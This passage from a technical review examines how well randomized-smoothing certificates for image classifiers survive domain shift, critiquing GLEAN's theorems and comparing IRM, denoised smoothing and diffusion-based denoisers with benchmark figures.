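| σ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.410 | 0.377 | 0.275 |

At σ = 0.12, GLEAN barely beats the constant answer on two sets and loses on the third. At σ = 0.25, it loses on all three. Qiao and colleagues prefer ACR for comparing methods whose accuracy curves cross, but here it favours a program that does not use the image. Sun, Mao and colleagues described this weakness of ACR.

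Accuracy is a fairer measure. On coloured MNIST, where shape allows at most 75%, GLEAN reaches 64.3% at σ = 0.12 and 66.1% at σ = 0.25, so it has clearly learned to read digits. On CelebA and DomainNet, its accuracy falls from 62% and 63% at the lower noise level to 56% and 53% at the higher one. Every percentage reported for these two sets is a whole number, which suggests that the researchers certified only 100 images from each. With so few images, chance can move a result by five points or more, so 56% and 53% are not distinguishable from guessing. GLEAN does stop the classifier from following the cue, which would give 10% accuracy, but the evidence that it learns to recognize smiles or animals instead is much weaker.

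### How GLEAN works

GLEAN combines a training method meant to remove the cue with a different way of computing the certificate.

The training method is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with coloured MNIST. It searches for a representation of the image on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Colour fails this requirement because it is right 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, so a classifier that uses colour should be more confident in the second. In log-odds, the usual scale for a network's scores, the best values are 1.39 and 2.20. Shape meets the requirement because it is right 75% of the time in both domains, which makes the best value 1.10 in each.

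The practical version of IRM turns this into a penalty. Let Φ(x) be the network's score for image x, and let R_d be its average error in training domain d. Training minimizes

the sum over training domains d of R_d(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_d(w·Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The number w multiplies all the scores. If slightly larger or smaller scores would reduce the error in some domain, the gradient with respect to w is not zero in that domain and the penalty grows. A large λ therefore pushes the network towards features that warrant the same confidence in every domain. On coloured MNIST, IRM without smoothing raised target accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, while training accuracy fell from 87.4% to 70.8%.

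To compute the certificate, GLEAN splits the network into an encoder Ψ, which turns the image into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a classifier β, which turns the code into a label. It adds Gaussian noise to the code, not to the pixels, and takes a vote among β's predictions. The standard formula then gives a radius R_z in the latent space.

An attacker changes pixels, so this radius has to be converted. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, had already shown how, in work meant to speed up certification. They use an encoder with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that for any two images x and x′,

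‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

A pixel perturbation smaller than R_z/L then moves the code by less than R_z, so the prediction cannot change. Both methods use layers that preserve distances and GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values and never increases the distance between two inputs. This makes L 1, so the latent radius is valid in pixel space without reduction.

With two classes, the vote adds nothing to GLEAN's guarantee because β is only the final linear layer. The certified radius of a linear two-class classifier is the distance from the code to the decision boundary, which a program could calculate with one division. Sampling 100,000 noisy codes gives a slightly conservative estimate of this distance, capped at 3.8σ. The certificate comes from the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so GLEAN loses randomized smoothing's ability to work with any network. Qiao and colleagues tested GLEAN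 only on networks with three or four layers.

### What the two theorems establish

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* presents two theorems as a guarantee of certified robustness across domains. For a single image, Theorem 1 is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applied to the latent code z, and this part is sound. Theorem 1 also states that images from two different domains have the same prediction and certified radius if their latent codes are the same.

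This addition is true but nearly trivial. The vote depends only on the code, so equal codes produce equal votes, whatever the domains are and whether or not the code captures anything causal. The proof is meant to show more. It starts with two images that have the same predicted label. Because the link between causal factors and labels is assumed to be stable, it concludes that β treats their codes alike, and then assumes that noise does not change this. That does not follow, because one code may be far from the decision boundary and the other close to it. At σ = 0.12, votes of 99% and 60% for the same class give radii of 0.28 and 0.03.

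Checking the condition for a new domain requires images from that domain and knowledge of which source images share their causal factors, so nobody can check it in advance. Once an engineer has a target image, the condition is unnecessary, because the engineer can encode that image and certify it directly. A weaker but more useful statement is that if the codes of two images are a distance D apart, and D is smaller than the first image's latent radius R_z, then both images have the same prediction and the second has a latent radius of at least R_z − D. But IRM does not limit D for images outside its training data.

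Theorem 2, which converts the radius to pixel space, is wrong as written. It defines g as the majority vote of β(Ψ(x + η)), which adds noise to the pixels, but computes the radius for a different classifier, which adds noise to the code. A one-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose the encoder returns the absolute value of x, which satisfies L = 1, and β returns A whenever the code is below σ/2. At x = 0, adding noise to the code gives A 69% of the votes and a radius of σ/2. Adding noise to the pixel gives A only 38%, so g returns the other class even without any perturbation.

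A simple repair is to define the smoothed classifier with latent noise, as the majority vote of β(Ψ(x) + η), which is the definition Zeng and colleagues use. The proof works for that classifier. GLEAN's certification procedure also adds noise to the latent code, so its reported radii are valid for the classifier it runs, on both source and target images. There is still no proof that those radii will be large, or the predictions correct, in a new domain.

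IRM cannot fill this gap. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it finds stable features for linear models with enough sufficiently varied training domains, but say they could not extend the proof to nonlinear models. For the nonlinear case, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that almost minimizes the IRM objective but relies on unstable features for most test inputs, and does worse than chance when the target domain is different enough.

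### Where the improvement comes from

GLEAN's IRM penalty requires a domain label for every training image, whereas Gaussian augmentation, MACER, SmoothAdv and consistency regularization, in their standard forms, pool all the images. No method could identify colour as the unstable feature from the pooled images alone, because colour is the better predictor. Comparing GLEAN with these methods therefore shows the value of knowing and using the domains, but gives little evidence about latent noise or the Lipschitz encoder.

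Qiao and colleagues' ablations, which remove one component at a time, support the same conclusion. Without the invariance penalty, GLEAN did much worse on coloured MNIST and also did worse on CelebA and DomainNet. Removing the Lipschitz constraint had a small effect on coloured MNIST, reduced performance on CelebA and improved it on DomainNet. This second comparison is uncertain because L is unknown without the constraint, so the latent radius can't be converted into a pixel radius. The study does not include the most informative experiment, which would be to train an ordinary network with the IRM penalty and noisy pixels, then certify it with standard smoothing.

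How the settings are chosen matters as much as the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM with standard training on coloured MNIST, without smoothing. When the settings were chosen using labelled images from the target domain, where the colours reverse, IRM classified 65.2% of that domain's images correctly and standard training 30.0%. When they were chosen using only images from the training domains, both got about 10%.

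This happens because colour predicts the label better on source images, so choosing the most accurate model there selects one that follows colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports the same difficulty in its experiments, where choosing a model on the training domains would give a notably larger error on the target images than a predictor that ignores the image. According to *Fishr* (2021), which proposes an alternative to IRM, even the settings in the original experiment, including a λ of about 91,000, came from a random search over 50 trials.

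Qiao and colleagues use λ = 10,000 on all three datasets but vary the number of training epochs. They do not describe choosing λ or the number of epochs from source images alone. Their plots show results improving as λ rises, up to about 10,000 on coloured MNIST and 1,000 on CelebA, but an engineer would need labelled target images to make those plots.

### How much of the loss a misleading cue explains

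These experiments show that a reversed cue is enough to destroy certified accuracy. Because the researchers built all three tests around such a cue, the results don't show that reversed cues cause the loss in general. Fog and low contrast reduce certified radii without reversing any link between a feature and the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that coloured MNIST is unusual among the standard datasets. In the others, including PACS, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label.

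Their results indirectly test whether cues that vary between the training domains caused most of the loss on ordinary collections. If so, a method designed to remove those cues should help there, but it mostly did not when its settings were chosen on source images.

| Collection | Standard training, target accuracy | IRM, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% |
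| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| DomainNet (all six styles) | 41.2% | 35.7% |

These are accuracies of ordinary networks on clean images, not certified accuracies. They also don't rule out that misleading cues are common and that IRM fails to find them. The wildlife pictures in Terra Incognita are a plausible case, since each camera photographs the same background repeatedly and a network can learn which animals usually appear there.

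## What predicts how much survives

Published losses of certified robustness range from 6% for a new image style to about 80% for a reversed colour cue. Some of this variation comes from how researchers average the radii and choose the noise level. The rest depends on the images, the classifier and the strength of the noise.

### The losses on one scale

The 6% that Alhamoud and colleagues report for PACS is hard to compare with the other figures, because it may cover correct predictions only. In that case, the average certified radius (ACR) over all images fell further, by about 20% if the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images is the guide. The noise-trained network's accuracy on noisy images is a better guide, because the smoothed classifier g takes its votes from such images. At a noise level of 0.25, that accuracy fell by 18%. The share of ACR that remains is then

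0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.77,

a loss of about 23%. The accuracies at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 give losses of 20% and 25%. These are estimates, since the base classifier's accuracy on single noisy copies can differ from the accuracy of g. If the 6% already counts wrong predictions as zero, it needs no conversion.

| Target images | Fall in ACR over all images | Noise level σ | Source domains | Pretraining |
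|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unseen style | 6%, or about 23% (estimate) | best at each radius | three | ImageNet |
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | about 24% to 29% (rough estimate) | best at each radius | four | ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 21% | 0.25 | one | none reported |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 29% | 0.25 | one | none reported |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 57% | 0.5 | one | none reported |
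| Coloured MNIST | about 80% | 0.25 | two | none reported |

If the 6% refers to the mean radius among correct predictions, the loss on PACS is about the same as the average loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Yet researchers cite the PACS result as evidence that certified robustness carries over and the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that it is fragile. Much of the apparent disagreement would then come from the choice of average.

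The last row is less comparable with the others because *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* compares results on coloured MNIST with results on MNIST without colours, rather than one classifier's results on its source and target domains. Its main results for CelebA and DomainNet cover only target images, so they don't show how much certified robustness was lost.

The PACS and hospital results also use the best noise level at each radius, which no single classifier can match. For example, *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports that ordinary smoothing on ImageNet had a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 66.4% with σ = 0.25 and 43.6% with σ = 1. At radius 3.0, the figures were 0% and 10.4%, respectively. Taking the best value at each radius gives a curve with an area of roughly 0.93 under it, while the best single classifier has an ACR of 0.789.

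The large loss on ImageNet has several possible causes that the experiments don't separate. Compared with the CIFAR-10 test, the ImageNet test has a hundred times as many classes, larger images and twice the noise. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and noise level as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its loss was 29%, compared with 21% for CIFAR-10. Having more classes may therefore explain part of ImageNet's larger loss.

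Pretraining complicates the comparison because it changes which images are new to the network. According to *LAION-C* (2025), most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. But *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) reports that large pretraining sets do not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. A smoothed classifier usually needs some training on noisy images, so it may not keep all the benefits of its pretraining.

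### The strength of the noise

The PACS results point to a possible predictor that Alhamoud and colleagues don't discuss. For each type of noise or deformation, they trained networks to withstand it and then measured the networks' accuracy on altered images. The table, calculated from their results, gives target accuracy as a share of source accuracy.

| Alteration | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
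|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 85% | 80% |
| Scaling | 86% | 81% |
| Translation | 86% | 78% |
| Rotation | 84% | 70% |
| Affine transformation | 85% | 66% |
| Cosine warp | 79% | 60% |

In every row, the networks kept less of their accuracy in the new domain when the alteration was strong. Raising σ to get larger radii may therefore mean losing a larger proportion of accuracy when the domain changes. The effect is small for Gaussian noise, though, and these accuracies are for base classifiers, so they suggest a risk for certificates but don't measure it.

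### Visual similarity

It seems natural to expect larger losses on images that look less like the training images. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers usually use to judge how realistic generated images are. To compute it, a program runs two sets of images through a network trained on ImageNet and records a long list of feature values for each image. It then summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features, and calculates

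FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the average features of the two image sets. The second measures how differently the two sets spread around their averages, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A variant called R-FID takes its features from an adversarially trained network.

Neither FID nor R-FID predicted the losses on PACS. Photographs were the most distant target, with an FID of 34.3 and an R-FID of 87.7, but certified robustness fell least on them. The ACR against translation was 0.1 higher on photographs than on the three source styles. Alhamoud and colleagues also found no useful relationship for pixel perturbations or the other deformations.

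However, the test was very unlikely to succeed with only four targets, because four points need a correlation of at least 0.95 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Photographs were also a misleading case. The network had already seen photographs during pretraining on ImageNet, but FID measured their distance only from the art, cartoons and sketches.

There are better reasons to doubt that any such distance could reliably predict how much certified accuracy survives. FID is symmetric, so the distance between sketches and photographs is the same in both directions, even though one kind of picture may be much easier to classify. FID also doesn't use labels. In coloured MNIST, the target images contain the same digits in the same two colours as the source images, so the FID between them would probably be small even though most of the certified accuracy disappears.

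### Spatial frequency and contrast

Spatial frequency is a better predictor for common corruptions. Smoothed classifiers lose more average certified radius (ACR) to low-frequency corruptions than to high-frequency ones, but much of the low-frequency loss comes from fog and reduced contrast.

*OODRobustBench*, a large study of attacks, found a similar pattern in networks trained mainly on adversarial examples, without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, their adversarial accuracy (the share of images classified correctly while under attack) fell by an average of 32 percentage points for reduced contrast and 30 for fog, but by only 8 to 12 for the three kinds of noise. Gaussian smoothing therefore can't be the only reason that faint images are difficult. The result fits the calculation that fading an image brings it closer to images of other classes.

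Contrast is also easy to measure in advance. If target images have about half the contrast of source images but are otherwise similar, the fading formula gives a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss. Photographs and sketches differ in more than contrast, and nobody appears to have tested whether frequency or contrast predicts losses in certified robustness between styles.

### A stronger backbone

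The backbone is the main part of a network and extracts features from the image. Alhamoud and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with ViT-Base, a transformer that divides the picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. On PACS, ViT-Base had higher certified accuracy on both source and target images, and higher target ACR for pixel perturbations and all five deformations.

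This is good evidence that a stronger backbone improves certified robustness in a new domain. It doesn't show that the backbone reduces the proportion of robustness lost, because results on the source domain improved too. ViT-Base also has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of size.

*OODRobustBench* comes closer to separating the two improvements, but it measures robustness to attacks rather than certified robustness. It fits a line that predicts each model's robustness on shifted images from its robustness on source images, then measures how far each model is above or below that line. Of the architectures tested, vision transformers were furthest above it. Larger models also did better than predicted when the images changed, but worse than predicted against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

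### Robustness on source images

*OODRobustBench* is the largest study of whether source robustness predicts target robustness, with 706 models and more than 60,000 evaluations. It measures robustness to attacks, not certified robustness. For most image shifts, a straight line predicting target robustness from source robustness explained over 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy showed no evident relationship with robustness on shifted images.

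Knowing which of two models will be more robust on shifted images does not establish whether either will be robust enough. One of the strongest CIFAR-10 models had an adversarial accuracy of 70.7% on source images and 44.4% on shifted ones, while one of the weakest had 43.3% and 25.3%. The stronger model stayed ahead but lost more percentage points. For fog on ImageNet, the line relating source robustness to shifted robustness had a slope of about 0.1, so a ten-point gain on source images corresponded to a gain of about one point in fog. Extending the lines to perfect source robustness suggests that robustness would average 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

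Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training include a more extreme example. On the TerraIncognita wildlife pictures, the better of two training methods had an adversarial accuracy of 58.6% on source images, compared with 52.9% for the other. At the new camera sites it was still better, but only slightly, with 5.5% compared with 4.0%.

The line was also less reliable for noise, fog, contrast and two of the natural shifts, and even less reliable when the researchers excluded the worst models. This matters because engineers normally choose between good models. One CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and its source robustness would not have predicted this.

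No study of similar size appears to exist for certificates, but a small comparison is possible. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), an earlier version of Sun, Mehra and colleagues' corruption study, reports the ACR of ten training methods on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all with the same network design and noise level. A straight line fitted to these results gives the following values.

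| CIFAR-10 test images | Share of variation in ACR explained by clean ACR (R²) |
|---|---|
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.86 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.62 |
| All 15 common corruptions | 0.80 |
| Ten other corruptions (CIFAR-10-C̄) | 0.85 |

Source ACR therefore predicted fairly well which method would do better on corrupted images, but less well for low-frequency corruptions. The comparison covers only ten methods, several of which share components, so the true relationship could be much weaker.

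AutoAugment, which learns a set of image alterations to use in training, was an exception. Its ACR was slightly higher than that of plain Gaussian augmentation on the 15 common corruptions (0.372 against 0.363), but lower on clean images (0.411 against 0.461) and on the other ten corruptions (0.304 against 0.314). Sun, Mehra and colleagues think it did well on the common corruptions partly because its training alterations overlap with them. An engineer who tested only the common corruptions could choose the wrong method for other conditions.

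The relationship can reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this for performance in general, and it also happens with certificates on coloured MNIST.

### What an engineer can measure before deployment

An engineer who has labelled target images can measure the loss of certified robustness directly by certifying the classifier on them at the noise level planned for deployment. If the engineer also uses target images to choose σ, the final test needs a separate set.

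The number of images limits what such a test can detect. Suppose certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 48.6% on source images. With 500 images from each domain, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy between domains is about 6 percentage points. A relative loss of 23%, or 11 points, would be easy to detect. A relative loss of 6% is 3 points, and the engineer would need more than 2,000 images from each domain to distinguish it from chance.

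An engineer can rule out a bad classifier early without drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each image. It is enough to add noise once to each labelled target image and record how often the base classifier f is right. An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius r only if f classifies at least a share Φ(r/σ) of its noisy copies correctly. Certified accuracy at r therefore cannot exceed f's average accuracy on noisy images divided by Φ(r/σ), apart from sampling error. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the divisor is 0.977, so if f classifies only 40% of the noisy target images correctly, certified accuracy is at most about 41%.

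Without target labels, the certified ratio and the abstention rate can reveal some losses but not confident mistakes. To look for some of those mistakes, the engineer can alter labelled source images to imitate the expected conditions, such as fog or a different camera, since the original labels still apply. These tests should cover several strengths of shift, because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another at a given strength may disappear when the shift is slightly stronger. If the training data come from several hospitals or camera sites, the engineer can also hold out each one in turn and certify a classifier trained on the others.

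*OODRobustBench* tested another method that needs no target labels. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two gave the same answer on attacked images in the source domain and in the target domain. Across pairs, the relationship between the two agreement rates was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.99 for a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 for impulse noise. In earlier work on clean accuracy, the line for agreement closely matched the line for accuracy, so researchers could use it to estimate target accuracy from a known source accuracy. The same method could be tried with smoothed classifiers by counting how often two of them certify the same class at a chosen radius, but there appears to be no published test of this. It would fail if all the classifiers relied on the same misleading cue. On coloured MNIST, for example, classifiers that follow colour would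 agree on every image in both domains, so the method would predict no loss.

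## The cost to clean accuracy, and attempts to avoid it

Certified accuracy in any domain cannot exceed the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images there, and smoothing lowers clean accuracy. The drop was large in 2019, but researchers have since recovered much of it, mainly by putting a denoiser in front of a strong pretrained classifier. The denoiser also learned from one kind of image, so a change of domain can now harm its performance as well as the classifier's.

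### What the noise hides

A network can reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but this loses detail. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, and averaging blocks of 4 by 4 divides it by four. To reduce the noise from σ = 1.0 to σ = 0.25, a network that only averaged would have to shrink a 224 by 224 pixel image to 56 by 56. Real networks remove noise more effectively than simple averaging, but they also lose detail. Large shapes remain recognisable, while classes that differ only in fine detail, such as similar breeds of dog, become hard to tell apart.

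Cohen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that larger images can have larger certified radii. A smoothed classifier for small images can be applied to versions twice as wide and twice as high by first averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. It then gives the same answers with twice the noise, so its certified radius doubles.

At a fixed image resolution, more noise lowers accuracy. In "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019), the smoothed ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

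Raising σ can increase the average certified radius (ACR) while lowering accuracy, because easy images gain radius and hard ones lose their certificates. For example, an image that gets 90% of the votes for the right class at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.32. At σ = 0.5, its radius is larger as long as its share stays above 74%. An image that starts with 60% of the votes can lose only 10 percentage points before its share falls below one half. Below that, it has no certificate, and g may return the wrong class.

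### The same cost on unseen images

Robust training also costs accuracy in a new domain, sometimes more than on source images. Alhamoud and colleagues measured this most directly in their experiments with adversarial training, which provides no certificates but makes a useful comparison. They trained the same type of network, a ResNet-50, in three ways:

- Standard training uses only clean images.
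- PGD training gives equal weight to clean images and adversarial examples. A program finds these examples by repeatedly moving the pixels in the direction that increases the error.
- TRADES penalizes the network if its prediction changes when a program perturbs the image.

The table gives accuracy on clean target images, followed by the number of percentage points that TRADES lost compared with standard training.

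| Collection | Standard, target | PGD, target | TRADES, target | Cost of TRADES, source | Cost of TRADES, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 72.3% | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 48.5% | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 25.3% | 16.9 | 18.8 |

On PACS, the loss of clean accuracy was more than twice as large in the unseen style as in the familiar ones. On the other datasets, the two losses were closer. The Camelyon17 figures for the new hospital varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about two points, so a three-point loss there could be partly chance. On the wildlife pictures in TerraIncognita, TRADES gave over 40% fewer correct answers than standard training at new camera sites, and about 20% fewer at familiar sites.

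Training with noise appears to have a similar effect. On PACS at a noise level of 0.25, the noise-trained network was 3.3 points less accurate on noisy images than the ordinary network was on clean images in the familiar styles. In the unseen style, the gap was 5.1 points. Both gaps are between base classifiers, so they only approximate the accuracy that the smoothed classifier g loses.

Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on a new task, which gave some reason to hope for a gain in clean accuracy rather than a cost. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the fine-tuning, which domain generalization doesn't allow.

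### Cleaning the image before classifying it

In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. They trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy of an image before the classifier labels it. Training the denoiser to produce an image that the classifier would label the same way as the clean one worked better than training it to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible.

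Even so, the method did worse than training with noise. On ImageNet, its smoothed classifier had 60% accuracy on clean images and 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 67% and 49% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. People normally use such models to generate pictures. During training, a program mixes clean images with increasing amounts of noise, and the network learns to recover the clean image. At step t of this process, the network sees

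x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n,

where x is the clean image, n is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Randomized smoothing instead uses x + σn, which leaves the picture at full strength. Multiplying this by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σn, so the two mixtures have the same distribution when

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, uses this match to produce each vote:

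1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ².
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, so that it looks like the images the diffusion model saw at that step.
4. Run the model once to estimate the clean image.
5. Classify the estimate.

The diffusion model expects pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so both the noise and the certified radius double on its scale. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0, which corresponds to α_t = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius to make it comparable with those in other studies.

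They combined a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with BEiT-large, a transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly without smoothing. The table compares the results with those of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks, and its fourth column shows how far g's accuracy fell below 88.6%.

| σ | Accuracy of g, noise training | Accuracy of g, diffusion denoiser | Points lost by BEiT-large | Certified accuracy at r = 0.5, noise training | Certified accuracy at r = 0.5, diffusion denoiser |
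|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 82.8% | 5.8 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 77.1% | 11.5 | 46% | 67.8% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 60.0% | 28.6 | 38% | 50.0% |

The gains are large, but smoothing at σ = 1.0 still reduces BEiT-large's accuracy by nearly a third. Part of the improvement comes from starting with a much better classifier, which was trained on additional images.

CIFAR-10 offers a fairer comparison, because Carlini and colleagues used a network trained only on that dataset, with 95.2% accuracy before smoothing. With a denoiser in front of this network, the smoothed classifier g reached 83.8% accuracy at σ = 0.25, compared with 77% for Cohen and colleagues, who trained their network on noisy images. With the heavier noise of σ = 1.0, however, denoising these small images gave only 33.2%, compared with 47% for noise training.

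Apart from their ability to generate images, diffusion models also have an advantage as denoisers because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately an unchanged classifier recognized the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 72.3% with a version trained on the full range of noise, 60.1% with one trained only at σ = 0.5, and 16.2% with one trained only at σ = 0.25. Training on the full range therefore improved accuracy even at a single noise level, and it lets an engineer change σ without training another denoiser.

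Certification takes considerable extra computation. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on a modern graphics card, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

### A poor denoiser cannot invalidate the certificate

Because the denoiser is part of f, the certificate remains valid even if poor denoising scatters the votes or shifts them to the wrong class.

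This also holds for a denoiser trained only on photographs and then given sketches. It may remove pencil lines or make them look more like part of a photograph. The computed radius is still reliable, but the label may be wrong.

The engineer has to add the noise before denoising, keep the denoiser fixed and measure the radius around the original image. A certificate for changes to the denoiser's output would not protect against someone who alters its input.

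### Why denoisers invent content

A single run of the diffusion model estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, given the images in its training set. A simplified calculation shows how this favours familiar pictures. Suppose some feature of the training images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If the noisy image has the value y for this feature, the best estimate of the clean value is

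(τ²y + σ²μ)/(τ² + σ²).

With τ = 0.5, the training mean μ has a weight of 20% at σ = 0.25, 50% at σ = 0.5 and 80% at σ = 1.0. As the noise increases, the denoiser relies less on the input image and more on what it learned in training.

Voting doesn't remove this bias. The noise in y averages out over many copies, but the pull towards μ is the same in all of them, so the classifier can make the same mistake on each one. An image from a new domain is more likely to have features far from the training mean, and the denoiser moves those the furthest. Real diffusion models are far more complicated than this formula, but the calculation suggests why a denoiser trained on another domain could produce confident errors as well as divided votes.

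Carlini and colleagues saw invented content most clearly when they ran the diffusion model in the usual way, removing a little noise at a time over many steps. At σ = 1.0, this produced sharp, realistic pictures, but some showed a different object from the original. Removing the noise in a single step gave blurrier but mostly faithful pictures, which classifiers recognized more often. The researchers attribute the difference to the fresh noise added at each step of the usual process, which destroys information about the original.

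A later experiment in the same study supports this. A multi-step procedure that adds no fresh noise did better than a single run of the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. But the procedure required 35 runs of the model for each noisy copy, which would make certification very slow.

Carlini and colleagues also blame invented content for weak results at large radii. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. Another reason may be that they used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet picture instead of the usual 100,000. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 copies allows about three wrong votes (0.03%), compared with about 100 (0.1%) with 100,000 copies.

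### Teaching the classifier to read denoised images

Even when the denoiser invents nothing, its output differs from a real photograph. If the model estimates the noise as n̂ when the true noise is n, the denoised image is

x + σ(n − n̂),

so any error in the estimate remains in the picture, multiplied by σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* calls the resulting mismatch a covariate shift, which normally means a change in the kind of input a classifier receives. Here the denoiser causes the change. It happens to ordinary source images, and it increases with σ even if nobody ever uses the system in a new domain.

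An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. But some denoised images no longer show the object in their label, and training on them with that label teaches the classifier to predict objects that aren't in the image.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore filters the training images. The method makes several denoised copies of each image and trains only on those that the classifier still labels correctly. It repeats the selection throughout training because the classifier's accuracy on denoised images gradually improves. If the classifier labels every copy of an image correctly, the method also trains on adversarially altered versions of those copies.

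On ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 2.0, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues. The accuracy of g at σ = 1.0 was higher too, at 66.2% compared with 60.0%. They changed only about 1% of the classifier's parameters. But they started with a different classifier, smaller than BEiT-large and pretrained on a huge collection of web images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

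Their test on CIFAR-10 does isolate it, because every version starts from the same classifier. The table gives results at σ = 1.0.

| Fine-tuning on denoised images | Accuracy of g | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 54.4% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 0.633 |
| Filtered copies and adversarial training | 48.1% | 43.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% | 0.784 |
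| The same, with adversarial training on every image | 11.2% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 0.374 |

The full method raised ACR by 24% but lost more than six points of accuracy, so on these images it trades accuracy for radius and does not avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with smoothing. Sun, Mao and colleagues had warned that discarding hard images can inflate ACR, but here certified accuracy also improved at every listed radius from 0.5 upwards, so the gain at those radii is real. The last row shows how much the filter matters, because adversarial training on images that had lost their content produced a classifier that did little better than guessing among the ten classes.

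*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* takes nearly the opposite approach and looks for the most harmful noise. It draws random noise, adjusts it in the direction that increases the classifier's error after denoising, and trains the classifier on the result. The table compares this method on ImageNet with an unchanged classifier and with fine-tuning on random noise.

| | Unchanged | Random noise | Harmful noise |
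|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of g, σ = 0.5 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| Certified accuracy, r = 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| Certified accuracy, r = 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy of g, σ = 1.0 | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| Certified accuracy, r = 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy, r = 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

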